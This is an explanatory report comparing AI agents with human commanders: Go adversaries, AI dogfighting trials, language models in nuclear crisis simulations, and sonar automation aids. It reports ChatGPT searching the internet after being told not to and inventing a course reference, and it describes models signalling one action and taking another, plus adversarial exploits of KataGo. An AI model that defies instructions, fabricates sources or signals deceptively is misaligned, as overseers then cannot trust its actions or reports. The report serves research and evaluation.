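Beating every ordinary opponent is poor evidence that a policy can withstand an opponent who has studied it. KataGo had been public since 2019 and many professionals and enthusiasts used it, but Wang and colleagues knew of no one who had exploited these weaknesses before. A navy could test a policy against its best captains for years and miss a similar flaw. However, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable.

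An enemy would find it much harder to use this attack against a submarine's learned policy. The Go adversary could see the whole board, but a submarine may not know where its opponent is. The adversary also needed about a million games against a copy of KataGo. Two submarines may meet only a few times, so an enemy would probably have to steal the policy or build a good imitation to train an adversary. The results against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo suggest that an adversary trained on an imitation would usually fail against the real policy, but Pelrine's wins suggest that an enemy captain could still learn something useful from its games.

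An enemy that found a flaw might be able to exploit it against every boat that carried the same software. Regular updates would help, since new training made KataGo almost immune to particular adversaries. They would help less if the enemy could obtain the updated version too, because the additional training that enabled an adversary to beat the May 2024 network took less than 1 per cent of the computing used to train that network.

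Human commanders also have weaknesses that an enemy can study. Crews with the Mark 48 torpedo tended to wait too long before firing, and a captain who trusts an opponent's habits may be fooled when the opponent fakes one. But an enemy can't copy a captain and practise against the copy a million times. Captains also differ, and one who survives a trick can warn the rest.

People and machines may also fail in different situations. According to Tseng and colleagues, an amateur could make the right defensive move against their attacks almost every time. An officer supervising a policy might therefore catch such an error, but only by examining the situation independently, because the policy's estimate could still show a near-certain win, as KataGo's did.

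## Air combat: from simulated dogfights to flight tests

Learned policies have flown real fighter aircraft against human pilots. But the best-documented contest between such a policy and an experienced pilot is still a 2020 simulation, whose rules favoured the policy.

### The AlphaDogfight Trials

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, held the AlphaDogfight Trials to find out whether a program could learn to dogfight, or fight another aircraft at close range. Eight teams had less than a year to develop agents that could fly a simulated F-16 fighter. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) ran the simulator and supplied practice opponents. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) describes opponents ranging from an aircraft that only flew straight and level to an agent that had learned through self-play.

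At the finals in August 2020, the agents fought APL's programs and then each other. Heron Systems, a small Maryland company, beat Lockheed Martin in the last round by 16 kills to 4. Heron's agent then fought an F-16 pilot with the call sign Banger, who flew wearing a virtual reality headset. Banger was a graduate of the Air Force's Weapons Instructor Course.

The agent won 5–0, according to DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020). Scharre's *AI's Inhuman Advantage* (2023) gives the score as 15–0 without explaining the count, but DeMay and colleagues, like DARPA, report five fights. If the agent and the pilot had been equally good, the agent would have won all five about 3 per cent of the time. The result is good evidence that the agent was better under these rules, but five fights against one pilot can't show by how much.

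Heron trained its agent by reinforcement learning. Nobody programmed the tactic it used most, a gun attack while the two aircraft flew towards each other. According to Janes, the company looked for faults in the agent by replaying its flights and holding debriefs with a subcontractor.

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) explains how Lockheed Martin's agent was trained. The agent consisted of three policies for flying the aircraft and a fourth that chose between them ten times a second. One of the three tried to settle behind the opponent, where the opponent could do little to escape. The other two attacked from any direction, one more aggressively than the other. Fighter pilots helped design rewards for good positions as well as hits. Hits alone, like captures in Generals.io, would have been too rare at first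 for the agent to learn from. The agent practised first against easy opponents, then mostly against those that were hardest for it to beat.

### What the simulation gave the agents

The simulator gave each agent its opponent's position, speed, orientation and damage with no sensor errors, and the agent could adjust its controls 50 times a second. Banger's headset displayed much of the same information, and an icon pointed towards the opponent when it was out of view. But he had to take this in and move the controls by hand.

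The scoring also simplified gunnery. An aircraft damaged its opponent whenever its nose pointed within one degree of it at a distance of 500 to 3,000 feet. The rate was

damage per second = (3000 − d) / 2500,

where d is the distance in feet. Damage therefore built up five times as fast at 500 feet as at 2,500. No bullets had to cross the gap, so a pilot didn't need to aim ahead of the target, as Launders had to with his torpedoes, and couldn't run out of ammunition.

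This formula made the last moments of a head-on pass very valuable. Suppose two aircraft approach each other at a constant speed and one keeps its nose on the other from 3,000 feet apart to 500. The final 300 feet make up 12 per cent of that distance but account for about 23 per cent of the damage. At a closing speed of 1,000 miles an hour, the aircraft cover those 300 feet in a fifth of a second.

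Pope and colleagues found that Lockheed Martin's agent seemed to stop attacking inside 800 feet to prepare for the next pass, while Heron's kept attacking. Lockheed's agent scored 7 per cent more shots in the final, but from further away, so each did less damage on average. It usually lost in the first exchange, often with Heron's aircraft almost destroyed too. Heron's 16–4 win therefore came from a fairly small difference in how the two agents handled the head-on pass.

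Pope and colleagues suspect that their training setup caused the problem. They had given the simulated aircraft ten times their normal health so that the agent would get more practice at shooting, and they hadn't included the opponent's remaining health in the agent's inputs. The agent therefore learned to value a good position for the next exchange even when shooting a moment longer would have won the fight.

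Human pilots have good reasons to avoid these passes. Training rules normally bar them from coming within 500 feet of each other or facing off directly, according to the Center for Public Integrity, whereas Heron's agent came within 100 feet of a collision. The rules prevent accidents, but they also make sense in combat, because a pilot who destroys an enemy at very close range may fly into the debris. In the contest, an aircraft lost health only when an opponent's guns hit it or it flew below 1,000 feet, so the agent had no incentive to learn to avoid debris.

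### Aim, reactions and tactics

Most of Heron's advantage over Banger seems to have come from accurate shooting in head-on passes. DeMay and colleagues report that Heron won with quick kills as the aircraft first met, while Banger used tactics close to those that F-16 pilots learn. In the fifth fight, Banger manoeuvred sharply out of the plane of the turn. This got him through the early passes and prolonged the fight, but he still lost.

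The matches between Lockheed's and Heron's agents are further evidence that gunnery was decisive. When Lockheed's agent survived the first exchange, it could generally gain and keep the better position. Heron's agent was therefore probably not better at the prolonged turning and positioning that makes up much of a conventional dogfight.

Tactics did matter, though. A Navy squadron commander who analysed the fights for TWZ was struck by the agent's gunnery and by its efficient use of energy, meaning the speed and height an aircraft can use to turn. The agent's choice to fly straight at its opponent was also tactical, although it worked only because the agent aimed so well and the rules did not account for debris. Lockheed's agent also beat a Weapons Instructor Course graduate 5–0, partly by exploiting mistakes that gave up a good position.

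Aim is harder to separate from reaction time. OpenAI delayed the reactions of its agents for the computer game Dota 2 by 200 milliseconds to match those of people. With a similar delay in the dogfight, Heron's agent would have reacted about 300 feet later in a head-on pass at 1,000 miles an hour. Rerunning the five fights with that delay, and then with errors in the opponent's reported position, would show how much each advantage helped the agent.

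The agents also had little need to study Banger, because an agent that can respond almost at once to its opponent's moves gains little from predicting them. Lockheed's agent received only the current situation and the changes over the previous ten time steps. That is too little to learn a pilot's habits, but fast reactions make up for much of this. A fighter turning at 9 g, about the F-16's limit, moves away from its previous straight path by roughly ½ × 88 × t² metres after t seconds. That is 2 centimetres in the fiftieth of a second before the agent's next adjustment, 1.8 metres in a fifth of a second, and more than a kilometre in five seconds.

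### The X-62A flights

Colonel Daniel Javorsek, who managed the programme for DARPA, told Fortune (2020) that the result came with "plenty of caveats" and that pilots never trust simulation alone. Pope and colleagues had already found that the same network gave outputs that differed by about a millionth on two types of processor. The agent made 50 adjustments a second, and these differences sometimes added up to turn a win into a loss. The researchers solved this by rounding the numbers, but a real aircraft differs from its simulation by much more than a millionth.

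In December 2022, DARPA and the Air Force began testing learned policies on the X-62A, an F-16 modified for experiments. The first flights used simulated opponents and weapons. An official told DARPA (2023) that the team had no major problems but found differences from the simulation. Breaking Defense reported that engineers could sometimes change the flight software within a day. They also programmed safety rules for the AI.

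In September 2023 the X-62A fought mock battles with an F-16 flown by a human pilot. The AI practised defensive manoeuvres first. It then flew nose-to-nose encounters in which the aircraft came within half a mile of each other at 1,200 miles an hour, according to AVweb's *DARPA Teaches AI How To Dogfight*. DefenseScoop (2024) reports 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023.

Safety pilots sat in the X-62A throughout and could switch off the AI. They never had to during the dogfights, according to Edwards Air Force Base, where the flights took place. DARPA reported that the aircraft had never broken the norms that human pilots follow for safe flight. These results are evidence that a learned policy can fly a fighter close to another aircraft without endangering it. They are weak evidence of how well it fought, because a safety pilot has no reason to take over from an AI that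 is losing but flying safely.

DARPA called the flights a world first in April 2024 but did not publish a score. A few weeks later, Fortune (2024) reported that some versions of the AI were already beating human pilots in the air. Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, flew in the X-62A and compared its AI with highly experienced F-16 pilots, according to Sandboxx's *The Air Force's dogfighting AI is already roughly equal in skill*. Both reports may be right, but nobody outside the programme can judge how strong the AI was without knowing the number of fights, the starting positions and the pilots' experience.

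The programme's main purpose was to find out whether people could trust machine learning to control an aircraft. An official told Defense News (2024) that it was "not primarily about dogfighting". The work has since moved to ordinary F-16s. According to DARPA (2026), an AI agent flew one in July 2026 after engineers fitted the aircraft with a conversion kit that left its core software unchanged. A pilot stays in the cockpit and can take back control with a switch.

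### Beyond visual range

AI systems now routinely fly mock dogfights, and the next step is combat at longer range, according to Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge*. At that range, pilots can't see each other and depend on radar, infrared sensors and reports from other aircraft. An opponent can jam a radar, switch off its own to avoid detection, or pretend to attack and then turn back. Missiles also take much longer to arrive than bullets, so both sides have to think further ahead.

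In May and June 2025 the German company Helsing tested an agent called Centaur on a Gripen E, a fighter built by Saab of Sweden. Centaur had learned through self-play, and Helsing (2025) reports that the agent could gain decades of simulated experience in 24 hours. During the flights Centaur manoeuvred the aircraft and signalled when to fire. The pilot decided whether to fire, and the missiles were simulated.

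On the third flight, Centaur faced a Gripen D with a human crew. TWZ's *Saab's Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements* (2025) describes fights that began at different distances, speeds and angles. The Gripen E tracked its opponent with its own sensors, and a radar aircraft supplied both sides with more information. In some of the fights, the testers cut off the radar aircraft's data to test how Centaur performed without it. These conditions were more realistic than those in AlphaDogfight, where the agent always had its opponent's exact position.

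Helsing claims that Centaur has "human-level capabilities". Marcus Wandt, a test pilot and Saab's chief innovation officer, flew with it and said that some pilots would still have a chance against such an agent, but that this would change fast. Both companies have a product to sell, and neither gave a score. They also didn't report whether the Gripen D's crew tried to deceive Centaur, so we can't tell from these flights how it would handle deception.

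The X-62A has also begun to use a real sensor. In April 2026 it intercepted a crewed T-38 jet 27 times in eight flights, according to El Cronista's *US Armed Forces adapted the X-62A fighter jet with AI*. An infrared sensor tracked the T-38 and passed the data to an AI agent, which steered the X-62A into position. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) presents this as a move away from simulated target data. The test is more relevant to submarines than the dogfights were, because an infrared sensor, like passive sonar, transmits nothing and gives a target's direction much more easily than its distance. However, Lockheed Martin didn't report any failed attempts or say whether the T-38 tried to escape.

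In November 2026 Saab announced that it had flown its own AI agent on the Gripen E in beyond-visual-range combat scenarios. The company trains such agents for millions of simulated flight hours, according to Halldale's *AI Agent Flies Fighter in Combat Trials*. Saab didn't release a score either. When DARPA announced its F-16 flights that July, its programme manager, Brigadier General James Valpiani, said that "many hard questions remain" about how well combat AI performs and how far people can trust it in the confusion of modern war.

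### Predicting the other pilot

At longer range, an agent can't rely on reacting quickly, so predicting what the opponent will do becomes more useful. APL has built a prototype copilot, VIPR, that makes such predictions in a simulator. It can advise a human pilot, fly the aircraft itself or direct uncrewed aircraft flying alongside.

Johns Hopkins APL's *AI Copilots Set to Engage the Future of Air Combat* (2024) describes VIPR's three main networks. The first represents the aircraft as a set of linked points and predicts how opponents will manoeuvre, even when several act together. The second monitors VIPR's own pilot and infers what the pilot has noticed, believes and intends to do. VIPR warns the pilot of any threat they seem to have missed. The third lets VIPR handle aircraft entering or leaving the fight.

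APL says that VIPR predicts complex manoeuvres accurately but gives no figures. A useful measurement would be the average error in an opponent's predicted position after, say, five, ten and thirty seconds. Researchers would need to compare this with the error from assuming that the aircraft will continue its present turn. That assumption may do well over a second or two, because an aircraft can't change direction instantly.

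There is also little evidence that VIPR helps pilots. John Winder, who co-leads the project and is not a pilot, said that he survives for about eight seconds in the simulation without VIPR but can win with it. Former pilots on the team enjoyed using it. APL was still preparing a formal evaluation when it published these remarks in June 2024. RealClearWire's *The Machines Are Here* (2025) claimed that pilots survive longer with VIPR but gave no figures.

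VIPR's predictions also differ from the opponent model that popular accounts credit to Launders. VIPR predicts what aircraft will do next from what they are doing now, and APL doesn't claim that it learns the habits of a particular enemy pilot. It would have a much better chance of learning its own pilot's habits, because that pilot could fly with it many times and has no reason to mislead it.

### How far the comparison with submarines goes

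In AlphaDogfight, each side knew from the start where the other was. Much of a submarine commander's work is finding that out, and the officers in Project Nemo had to spend most of their effort on it. Heron's agent did no searching, so its victory is no evidence that a policy could search well.

A computer's speed is also much less useful under water. An agent could adjust its controls 15,000 times in a five-minute fight, the longest that the contest allowed. In submarine warfare, a crew may have to wait several minutes for a contact's bearing to change enough to be informative, and a computer that analyses bearings faster than an officer would have to wait just as long.

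Quick reactions also cannot replace prediction when the weapon is slow. U-864 could travel more than 200 metres, over twice its own length, in the roughly two minutes that *Venturer*'s torpedo may have taken to reach it. Modern torpedoes that a crew can steer after launch reduce this problem, but firing one may still reveal the submarine's position, which the crew cannot undo.

An agent in a dogfight, by contrast, can correct a small error a fiftieth of a second later. A fight also lasts only minutes, so engineers can fly the agent many times, compare the results with the simulation, and improve both the agent and the simulation. A navy could do the same with practice encounters between submarines, but each might take hours or days.

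Supervision would also be harder on a submarine. A safety pilot can see that an aircraft is flying dangerously and take control at once. If a submarine's policy mistook a warship for a merchant ship, the boat could follow a safe course for hours before anyone had reason to intervene.

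## Language models and national security experts in simulated crises

Heron's dogfighting agent, Ataraxos and KataGo all trained on the contest in which people later tested them, with a reward for winning. A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, learns mainly by predicting the next word in an enormous amount of human writing. Further training then favours answers that people rate as helpful and harmless. The model can therefore discuss the Cuban missile crisis or what a nervous ally might want, which Ataraxos can't. But it has not played millions of rounds of the simulated crisis, so it has no tested strategy for winning.

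Black and Darken (2024), who develop AI for military wargames, note that success in games with fixed rules is hard to carry over to wargames. A language model avoids part of this problem because it can read a scenario that nobody has programmed and answer in words. Its answers are hard to judge because a political crisis has no agreed score, so researchers have mostly compared models with experts or with each other.

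### What 214 experts and three models chose

The most careful comparison with people is now dated, since it used models from 2023 and 2024. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) recruited 214 people with backgrounds in the armed forces, intelligence, government or academia and put them in 48 teams. Each team advised the US president in a fictional crisis near the Taiwan Strait, where many small Chinese militia vessels had met a US carrier group. The president's priorities, in order, were to protect American lives, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation.

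The teams made two rounds of decisions. In the first, they recommended a response and set rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. The researchers varied the weapon's accuracy and how well its crew had trained. The second round began after the president had used the weapon, regardless of the team's advice, and a misfire had caused casualties among the militia. The teams then planned a reply to China, which wanted either to escalate or to keep things as they were. Across both rounds, they could choose from 21 actions, ranging from diplomacy to an invasion.

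GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o received the same briefings. In each game, a single model wrote the whole discussion among an invented six-person team, then gave the team's decisions. The researchers ran 80 games for each version of the set-up.

For 16 of the 21 actions, there was no statistically significant difference between how often GPT-3.5 and the experts chose them. The same was true of 10 actions for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. With only 48 human teams, the comparison could have missed fairly large differences. The count also gives every action equal weight, so agreement on sanctions can offset disagreement on opening fire.

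All three models were more likely than the experts to order ships to hold fire unless fired upon. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to use the AI weapon, though only to pick targets. In the second round, all three tended to choose a surge in arms production, and GPT-3.5 was more likely to call up reserves or start a draft. GPT-3.5 fired on Chinese vessels more often when its briefing included the president's priorities, even though one of them was to avoid escalation.

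In the simulated discussions, the invented advisers made short statements, listed points for and against an option and rarely disagreed or answered one another, which Lamparth and colleagues call "farcical harmony". Instructions to argue didn't help. Longer discussions still led to more aggressive choices, which brought GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 closer to the experts but made GPT-4o more aggressive than them.

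In another test, the researchers described every member of a team as a strict pacifist, then as an aggressive sociopath, and found no significant difference in any model's choices. A model that doesn't adjust for such different personalities is of little use for predicting what a particular opposing captain will do.

The study doesn't show whether the experts or the models chose better. The designers made sure that no action was clearly best. People and models never played each other, and a team's choices in the first round didn't affect the second, whereas a commander has to deal with the results of the first decision and with an opponent who reacts to it. George Mason University's *Artificial Instinct* (2024) describes another Taiwan crisis game, in which the AI offered a broad range of responses, including some that the human players would have adopted had they thought of them, but ignored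 some of the questions put to it.

### The same question, asked five times

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, tested eight newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Two international security specialists wrote 151 scenarios, about half of them on escalation. In the escalation scenarios, the model advised a nuclear-armed state and chose between no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear weapons. The researchers asked each model every version of every question five times, shuffling the options, and collected about 380,000 answers.

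The models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8 to 23 per cent of their answers on escalation, depending on the model. Nuclear use was much rarer than threats. Gemini chose nuclear use most often, at 1.9 per cent, and was also the most likely to choose no escalation.

All five answers matched on only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. A model that picked its most frequent option 84.5 per cent of the time on every question would also give five identical answers 43 per cent of the time, but at least four of its answers would match on about 83 per cent of questions. The measured figure was 67 per cent, so the answers must be steady on some questions and scattered on others. Ataraxos also varies its moves, but with calculated probabilities. A commander who asks a language model once cannot tell whether it would usually give the same answer.

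Unlike the models of 2024, these gave different advice depending on which state they were advising. In otherwise identical scenarios, seven of the eight chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. Jensen and colleagues point out that such differences may make strategic sense, and that their test can't be used to determine whether they do. The test also consists of single questions, with no opponent who replies.

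### Payne's nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play against each other as the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

On every turn, a model assessed the situation and its opponent, then predicted the opponent's next action. It declared an intention, called a signal, and separately chose an action, which could differ from the signal. The 30 possible actions ran from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Payne gave each action a value between −95 and 1000, but the models saw only descriptions. Both sides' actions took effect at the same time. The side that had escalated further gained territory in proportion to the gap,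 and a large enough lead won the game outright. Twelve of the games also had a deadline, when whichever side held more territory would win.

The models could see what the opponent had signalled and done over the last five turns, and reminders of major nuclear surprises lasted longer. This gave them more information than Launders had about U-864, and the record contained no errors.

| Model | Average error of its forecasts | Average of actual minus predicted action | Forecasts within 50 points | Forecasts at least 200 points too low | Own actions within 50 points of its signal |
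|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 85 | −6 | 66% | 6% | 72% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97 | +43 | 59% | 11% | 75% |
| Gemini | 149 | −55 | 51% | 8% | 50% |

Claude was the best forecaster. GPT-5.2 tended to predict too much restraint and Gemini too much aggression. The errors are hard to judge in absolute terms because the ladder's values are unevenly spaced. An error of about 85 points near the bottom could mean predicting a diplomatic protest when the opponent launched air strikes deep inside the country, but near the top it is smaller than the gap between most neighbouring options. The paper doesn't report the error from simply predicting that the opponent would repeat its last action, which would have been a useful baseline.

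The models also wrote assessments of each other. Claude called GPT-5.2's leader a systematic bluffer, and GPT-5.2 noted that Claude's leader jumped several steps when it suited. Payne considers these portraits perceptive and says they emerged organically, but at least one closely matched the model's briefing. GPT-5.2 wrote that Gemini's leader was erratic and given to dramatic gestures, with "dangerously high risk tolerance", and its briefing had described the opposing leader in almost exactly those words. The Claude and GPT-5.2 examples are better evidence for Payne's view because they refer to things the opponent had done.

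The models also handled accidents poorly. In 18 of the 21 games, the simulation at least once raised an action at the nuclear levels by one to three steps and showed this only to the side that had taken the action. No model told its opponent that an escalation had been unintended, and the opponents treated these escalations as deliberate. They lacked the real explanation for what they saw, as *Venturer*'s crew may have if the U-boat's zigzag was really an error in their plot.

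### Deception, and one exchange step by step

Claude's signals were reliable when little was at stake. For actions valued below 200, which stop short of a nuclear test, it did roughly what it had announced 84 per cent of the time. Between 200 and 500 it went further than announced 70 per cent of the time, and above 500 it did so 60 per cent of the time. Payne reads this as a strategy of building trust and then exploiting it. However, according to his description of the procedure, each side saw the other's signal only on the following turn, together with the action. If so, a false signal could mislead the other side only about moves after the one it came with.

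The end of a game between GPT-5.2 and Gemini shows how a player's expectations about its opponent can fail. The game was limited to 20 turns, and both leaders were told that defeat would destroy their government.

On turn 17, GPT-5.2 signalled that it would move tactical nuclear weapons forward, and did so. On turn 18, it signalled a nuclear threat against Gemini's forces but launched a conventional assault, a much lower step on the escalation ladder. This gave Gemini a fresh example of GPT-5.2 doing less than it had announced.

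On turn 19, Gemini was ahead on territory. It wrote that its opponent's actions consistently failed to match its words, and that the opponent would fear Gemini's nuclear superiority. It predicted all-out conventional war (a value of 100) and concluded that the nuclear warnings were a bluff.

GPT-5.2 wrote that it was losing on the only measure that counted and that this turn had to prepare for the final turn. It predicted that Gemini would widen its nuclear strikes. It signalled and chose a campaign of several tactical nuclear strikes, valued at 725, which it described as "strictly limited to military targets". The accident rule then raised the action by three steps to full strategic nuclear war, and Gemini lost. Gemini's forecast of GPT-5.2's action was 900 points too low, and would have been 625 too low without the accident.

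Payne presents this as GPT-5.2 exploiting its reputation for restraint, but on the decisive turn GPT-5.2 accurately signalled its choice. Gemini relied on the pattern and gave too little weight to the fact that its opponent was losing with two turns left. In another game, Gemini's written reasoning noted that repeated false alarms might hide a real strike, but it then predicted only a threat.

Claude made a similar mistake. It led GPT-5.2 comfortably on turn 11 of a 12-turn game and treated GPT-5.2's restraint as a sign of weakening resolve, but GPT-5.2 then escalated sharply and won. Against other models, Claude won all six of its games without a deadline but only two of six with one. GPT-5.2 won none of four games without a deadline and six of eight with one. Payne didn't run the same scenario both with and without a deadline, so he can't fully separate the deadline's effect from that of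 the rest of the scenario. Still, in these games, an opponent's behaviour with plenty of time left was a poor guide to what it did when time was running out.

The models' written reasoning may not explain their decisions. Each model wrote its assessment first and was given that text when it decided, so the assessment could have influenced the decision, but this doesn't prove that the stated reasons caused it. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 often described its losing position accurately and then did little about it.

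### How often they used nuclear weapons

At least one side reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 95 per cent of the games. Claude did so in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 and GPT-5.2 in 64. Payne told Axios that the models were "sanguine" about crossing the threshold (*AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, 2026). The models never chose any of the eight options for making a concession. Full strategic nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases the accident rule raised GPT-5.2's actions to that level.

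The 95 per cent figure covers every action valued at 450 or more. Two of those actions are threats to attack cities, so a model could be counted without using a weapon. The figure is also a share of games, and a typical game contained about 31 decisions. By one of Payne's counts, the models chose an action at this level 28 times before the final turn of a game. Even if both sides had also done so on the final turn of every game, the total would be 70 out of roughly 650 decisions, or about one in nine. That is closer to the rates that Jensen and colleagues found for single answers than the 95 per cent figure suggests.

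The rules encouraged escalation too. The side that escalated further gained territory, and threats against cities counted in full only after someone had used a nuclear weapon. In one scenario, the players were told that success required "decisive nuclear action". The country profiles resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Payne replies that all the models received the same material and behaved very differently, and that their styles persisted whichever country they played. This is a good argument that the prompts don't explain the differences between the models, but it doesn't show how much the prompts increased escalation by all three.

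*Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critical post on the study, questions the design and interpretation of the accident rule, which could only escalate actions. Payne says plainly in the text that GPT-5.2 never chose all-out war, but in his totals by model he still counts it as reaching that level in 14 per cent of its games.

The most serious gap is that no people played the same game. Human players might also use nuclear weapons freely in a simulation where doing so is rewarded and nobody dies. Payne compares the models with the historical record since 1945, in which leaders faced real consequences. He accepts that such simulations need calibrating against human behaviour and that 21 games are too few to establish every finding.

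Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, go further. They praise the study's design but argue that games between language models provide data about the models and little evidence of how people would behave in a crisis. They suggest that the models escalate because of their training texts. The published literature on nuclear strategy is mostly about threats and resolve, and governments publicly overstate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, so these texts contain much less about backing down. This is plausible, but nobody has tested it by changing the training texts. On relevance, Payne answers that nobody proposes to let such models make nuclear decisions, but armed forces already use AI for analysis and decision support. That use requires data about the models.

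As a test of command, the simulation includes an adaptive opponent and consequences that build up from turn to turn. It leaves out the crew and the work of finding out what the opponent has just done, which the computer reported exactly.

### Four models before the examiners

In February and March 2026, the US Army War College, which educates senior officers, gave its oral examination to ChatGPT 5.2, Gemini 3.1, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.2 (Boyce, Nagl and Wheaton, 2026, *Can AI Pass the US Army War College?*). Three panels of staff used two or three questions from the official list, on subjects such as strategy and military organisation, then asked any follow-up questions they liked. Students know the list in advance and spend months on the courses it is based on, whereas the models received no course materials.

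All four models passed. Claude averaged an A and the others a B+. Six of the eight examiners rated the models' overall performance as average or better compared with graduating students. One examiner thought the best model was among the finest students of the past five years, while another comment was "barely passing".

The models performed worse as questioning went on. Gemini began well, but by the third question its answers were repetitive and its voice had become unrecognisable, and examiners compared it to a student who got tired. Grok began answering in terse bullet points after about 20 minutes. ChatGPT searched the internet after being told not to, and made up a reference to the course. It also received at least one B− in a single category, a grade that would fail a student if it stood. An officer who consults such a system throughout a long watch may get worse answers at the end than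 at the start, although some of these faults came from the voice software.

The examiners knew the candidates were machines, which could have raised or lowered the marks they gave. The statistical test of Claude's lead also treats the category marks as independent, though several came from the same examination. The lead is still fairly convincing, because Claude came out ahead with all three panels.

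Boyce and colleagues conclude that the models showed strategic knowledge at the level the examination measures, but that this does not reproduce the judgement that command requires. Their test supports the first conclusion better than the second, because the models didn't have to command anything. Nobody tried to deceive them, they committed no forces, and a weak answer only lowered their marks. On War Room (2026), the college's podcast, one participant described AI as a good staff officer that still makes mistakes, which seems to fit what the examiners saw.

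### Forecasting against people

Unlike the other tests, forecasting contests have correct answers. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, asks people and programs to assign probabilities to future events and scores the forecasts once the outcomes are known. Metaculus' *FutureEval* describes how developers enter these programs, called bots, and a hand-picked group of professional forecasters answers some of the same questions. One question from spring 2026 was how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter.

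*AI forecasting in 2026* follows a bot that came 37th of 551 in the summer 2025 Metaculus Cup, one of the platform's tournaments. Many entrants answered only a few questions, so this rank makes the bot look better than it was. It was also 37th among the 51 who answered more than three-quarters of the questions. The same bot came 23rd of 539 that autumn, and another came 33rd of 1,130 in spring 2026. Both results were still in the lower half among regular participants.

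A separate benchmark, ForecastBench, compares models with superforecasters, people chosen for their exceptional forecasting records. It can use the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower is better. In October 2025 the superforecasters scored 0.081 and GPT-4.5 scored 0.101, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*. Models have probably caught up since then, judging by the title of the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

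This is the strongest evidence here that language models can weigh scattered, incomplete information about as well as very good human judges. It covers a real part of a commander's job, deciding how likely something is. But the information is mostly public, and forecasters generally have much longer than a captain does when a contact is closing. A hostile submarine's captain may also change course because he or she suspects that someone is predicting it, whereas Tesla doesn't change its deliveries to thwart forecasters.

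A forecaster also does not have to act on the forecast. One who says 90 per cent on many questions and is right on nine in ten of them has done the job. A captain who is 90 per cent sure that a contact is hostile still has to decide whether that is enough to fire, and may face only one such decision in a career.

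## Automated aids in the submarine control room

A submarine crew has to keep revising its estimates as the boat and its contacts move. Software already does part of this work, and psychologists have studied how much more it should do, mostly by testing students on simplified versions of the job.

### Keeping track of contacts

Shayne Loft's group at the University of Western Australia uses a simulation of track management, which means following every contact near the boat and keeping its record up to date. Participants watch each contact's position and heading to classify it, mark when it comes closest, and dive the boat when necessary.

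The closest approach is hard to spot on a sonar plot of bearing against time. A passing contact draws an S-shaped curve, and it is closest where its bearing changes fastest, according to Salamon, Nicholls and colleagues (2025), in *Training SONAR spatial interpretation using virtual reality*. For a contact on a steady course, the earlier formula for bearings gives a bearing rate of

(w/r₀) / (1 + (w/r₀)²(t − t₀)²),

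which is greatest at t₀, the moment of closest approach. But the peak is quite flat. A contact that passes 5 kilometres away at 4 metres a second has a bearing rate of 2.75 degrees a minute at its closest, and still 2.2 degrees a minute ten minutes before and after. A participant can be sure of the peak only once the rate has clearly begun to fall.

In 2017 Chen, Visser and other colleagues of Loft reported three experiments with an aid that gathered and analysed information but left the decisions to the participant. They compared three ways of using the aid against working without it.

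| When the aid was on | Performance | Workload | Situation awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the time | Better | Lower | Worse |
| When the participant chose | Moderately better | Lower | Worse |
| When the computer detected a heavy load | No benefit | No benefit | Worse |

Situation awareness means knowing what is around you, what it means and what it is likely to do next. All three versions of the aid also made participants worse at an unaided task that required similar thinking, probably because they were watching the contacts less closely. However, when the aid stopped, they took over again without a significant loss of performance.

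An aid's degree of automation is how much of the task it does, from displaying data to carrying out the action. In 2020 Monica Tatasciore and colleagues compared a low-degree aid, which only gathered and analysed information, with a high-degree aid, which recommended decisions. The high-degree aid improved performance more and lowered workload, with no greater loss of situation awareness. Late in the session, the researchers either removed the aid or had it give wrong advice. Participants managed to return to manual work when they knew either aid had stopped, and when the high-degree aid's advice was wrong.

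In a 2022 study, Tatasciore and colleagues then compared a group with no aid, a group that received recommendations, and a group whose software carried out the actions by itself. The third group's results on routine tasks were perfect by default, and its workload fell. Its situation awareness and later manual work were no worse than those of the group without an aid.

But participants whose software acted by itself were less likely than those who received recommendations to notice when the software began to classify contacts wrongly late in the task. Immediately afterwards, they also classified contacts less accurately than people who had never had an aid. Having to accept a recommendation makes a person look at the contact at least briefly, which isn't necessary when the software acts by itself.

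Most participants in these experiments are undergraduates who learn the task shortly before the test. An aid may help them more than it would a trained operator, because they have more room to improve. They are also less likely to notice wrong advice, since they have never seen how real contacts behave. The experiments are therefore better evidence of how attention shifts when software takes over a task than of how large the effect would be on a submarine.

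### When the aid fails

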